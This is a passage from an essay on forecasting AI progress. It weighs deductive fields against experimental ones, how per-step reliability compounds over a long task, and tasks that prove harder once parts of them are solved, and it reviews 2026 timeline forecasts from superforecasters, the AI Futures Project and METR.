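Defector argues that AI should succeed less in fields that rely on experiment than in deductive fields, where reasoning alone can settle a question. Theoretical computer science is entirely deductive, and AI has produced a string of major results there too. Physics is less deductive. One OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (units of text) without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and physicists would still need experiments to choose between even a convincing theory and its rivals.

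These positions overlap more than they seem to, because experiments are tests too. The practical difference is how quickly and cheaply people can run them. If a computer checks a proposed solution in one second, it can check a million in under twelve days. If each check is a laboratory experiment that takes a week, a thousand laboratories would need about nineteen years to check that many. An AI that learns from checked attempts would therefore improve much more slowly at tasks that need such experiments, even with the same learning method.

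AI research lies between mathematics and laboratory science. People can test a new training method by training a model with it, but each test uses computing power.

Suppose a model could prove open theorems but, even with a generous budget for testing training methods, could not invent one as good as the best human method. That failure would be evidence against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, because the task has a clear measure of success. Since it would be only one task, forecasters should lower the correlation they assume between mathematics and AI research, but not to zero.

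Tasks also differ in how reliable a model has to be. A mathematician can discard failed proofs and keep one that a computer accepts, so a mathematical milestone measures a model's best work. In a task without such a check, a single mistake can ruin the result. If a job has 30 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and nobody catches the mistakes, the whole job succeeds only about 40% of the time.

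### Tasks that turn out to be larger

*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from about 2023, argues that people discover the full difficulty of some tasks only by solving parts of them. In 2007, cars drove themselves through a simulated town in a contest run by the US military's research agency. Sixteen years and millions of driverless miles later, they still weren't ready for general use. Engineers had to make a car that stayed in its lane before they could learn how it would cope with blowing rubbish, fire hoses, or people who put traffic cones on its bonnet to confuse it. One car drove into wet concrete. Similarly, cancer drugs that worked for only some patients helped show that cancer is many diseases.

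On this view, success at part of a task can raise the estimated difficulty of the whole. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI is 10 units away. A new milestone shows that AI is 2 units more capable than expected, but also reveals problems that add 1.5 units to the difficulty. The remaining distance falls by only half a unit. A forecaster who counts only the gain in ability will expect human-level AI too soon.

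However, the essay was too cautious about language models. Its author wrote that they had succeeded at only one kind of task, the kind a person could finish in a few minutes without background knowledge or revision. He compared this to a tennis player winning one tournament after another, which is no reason to expect a victory in the Tour de France. By 2026, AI agents were finishing software projects that would take a person months, and revising their work a great deal along the way.

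Forecasters also can't keep using the argument indefinitely. If projects of some type have usually turned out twice as hard as they looked, a forecaster should double the estimate at the start. Someone who can predict that they will raise it after every success is making the same mistake as the critic whose belief in AI falls whatever happens. The essay notes that forecasters can also overestimate the difficulty of specific tasks, since chess and a biology exam both turned out not to need general intelligence. Work on replacing a profession can keep revealing new requirements, whereas solving part of a theorem can't add any because its statement is fixed.

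### Timelines in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters gave this an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 if it happens this century. The experts' median year was 2050.

The panel expected AI to succeed at software much sooner. The median superforecaster thought that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. The gap of about twenty years between software and all professional work implies that they expected success at software to spread slowly to other work, or at least one occupation to remain beyond AI for a long time. Their software forecasts may also be too cautious. They expected the 80% time horizon to rise from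 1.5 hours when surveyed to about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives another reason to suspect that forecasts are too cautious. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was, as did Todd in his own March 2025 forecasts. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This record is strong evidence about forecasts for the next year or two, but weaker evidence about forecasts for 2047, which depend on occupations where AI has so far had less chance to surprise forecasters.

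The AI Futures Project, a different forecasting group, revised its dates in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They count AI as a superhuman researcher if a company would rather keep its automated researchers and lose all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given only a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

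They published ten days before the Riemann proof, and the reason they gave was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

2027 and 2047 refer to different milestones, so both could be right. But a change in the pace of AI progress affects every later forecast that depends on AI research. If the superforecasters assumed the old pace and the whole field moved to twice that pace, the remaining twenty years would shrink to ten, and their median would move to about 2037. The shift could be smaller, because METR's estimate covers a single company and automating some occupations may require things that faster AI research does not supply, such as experiments or regulatory approval.
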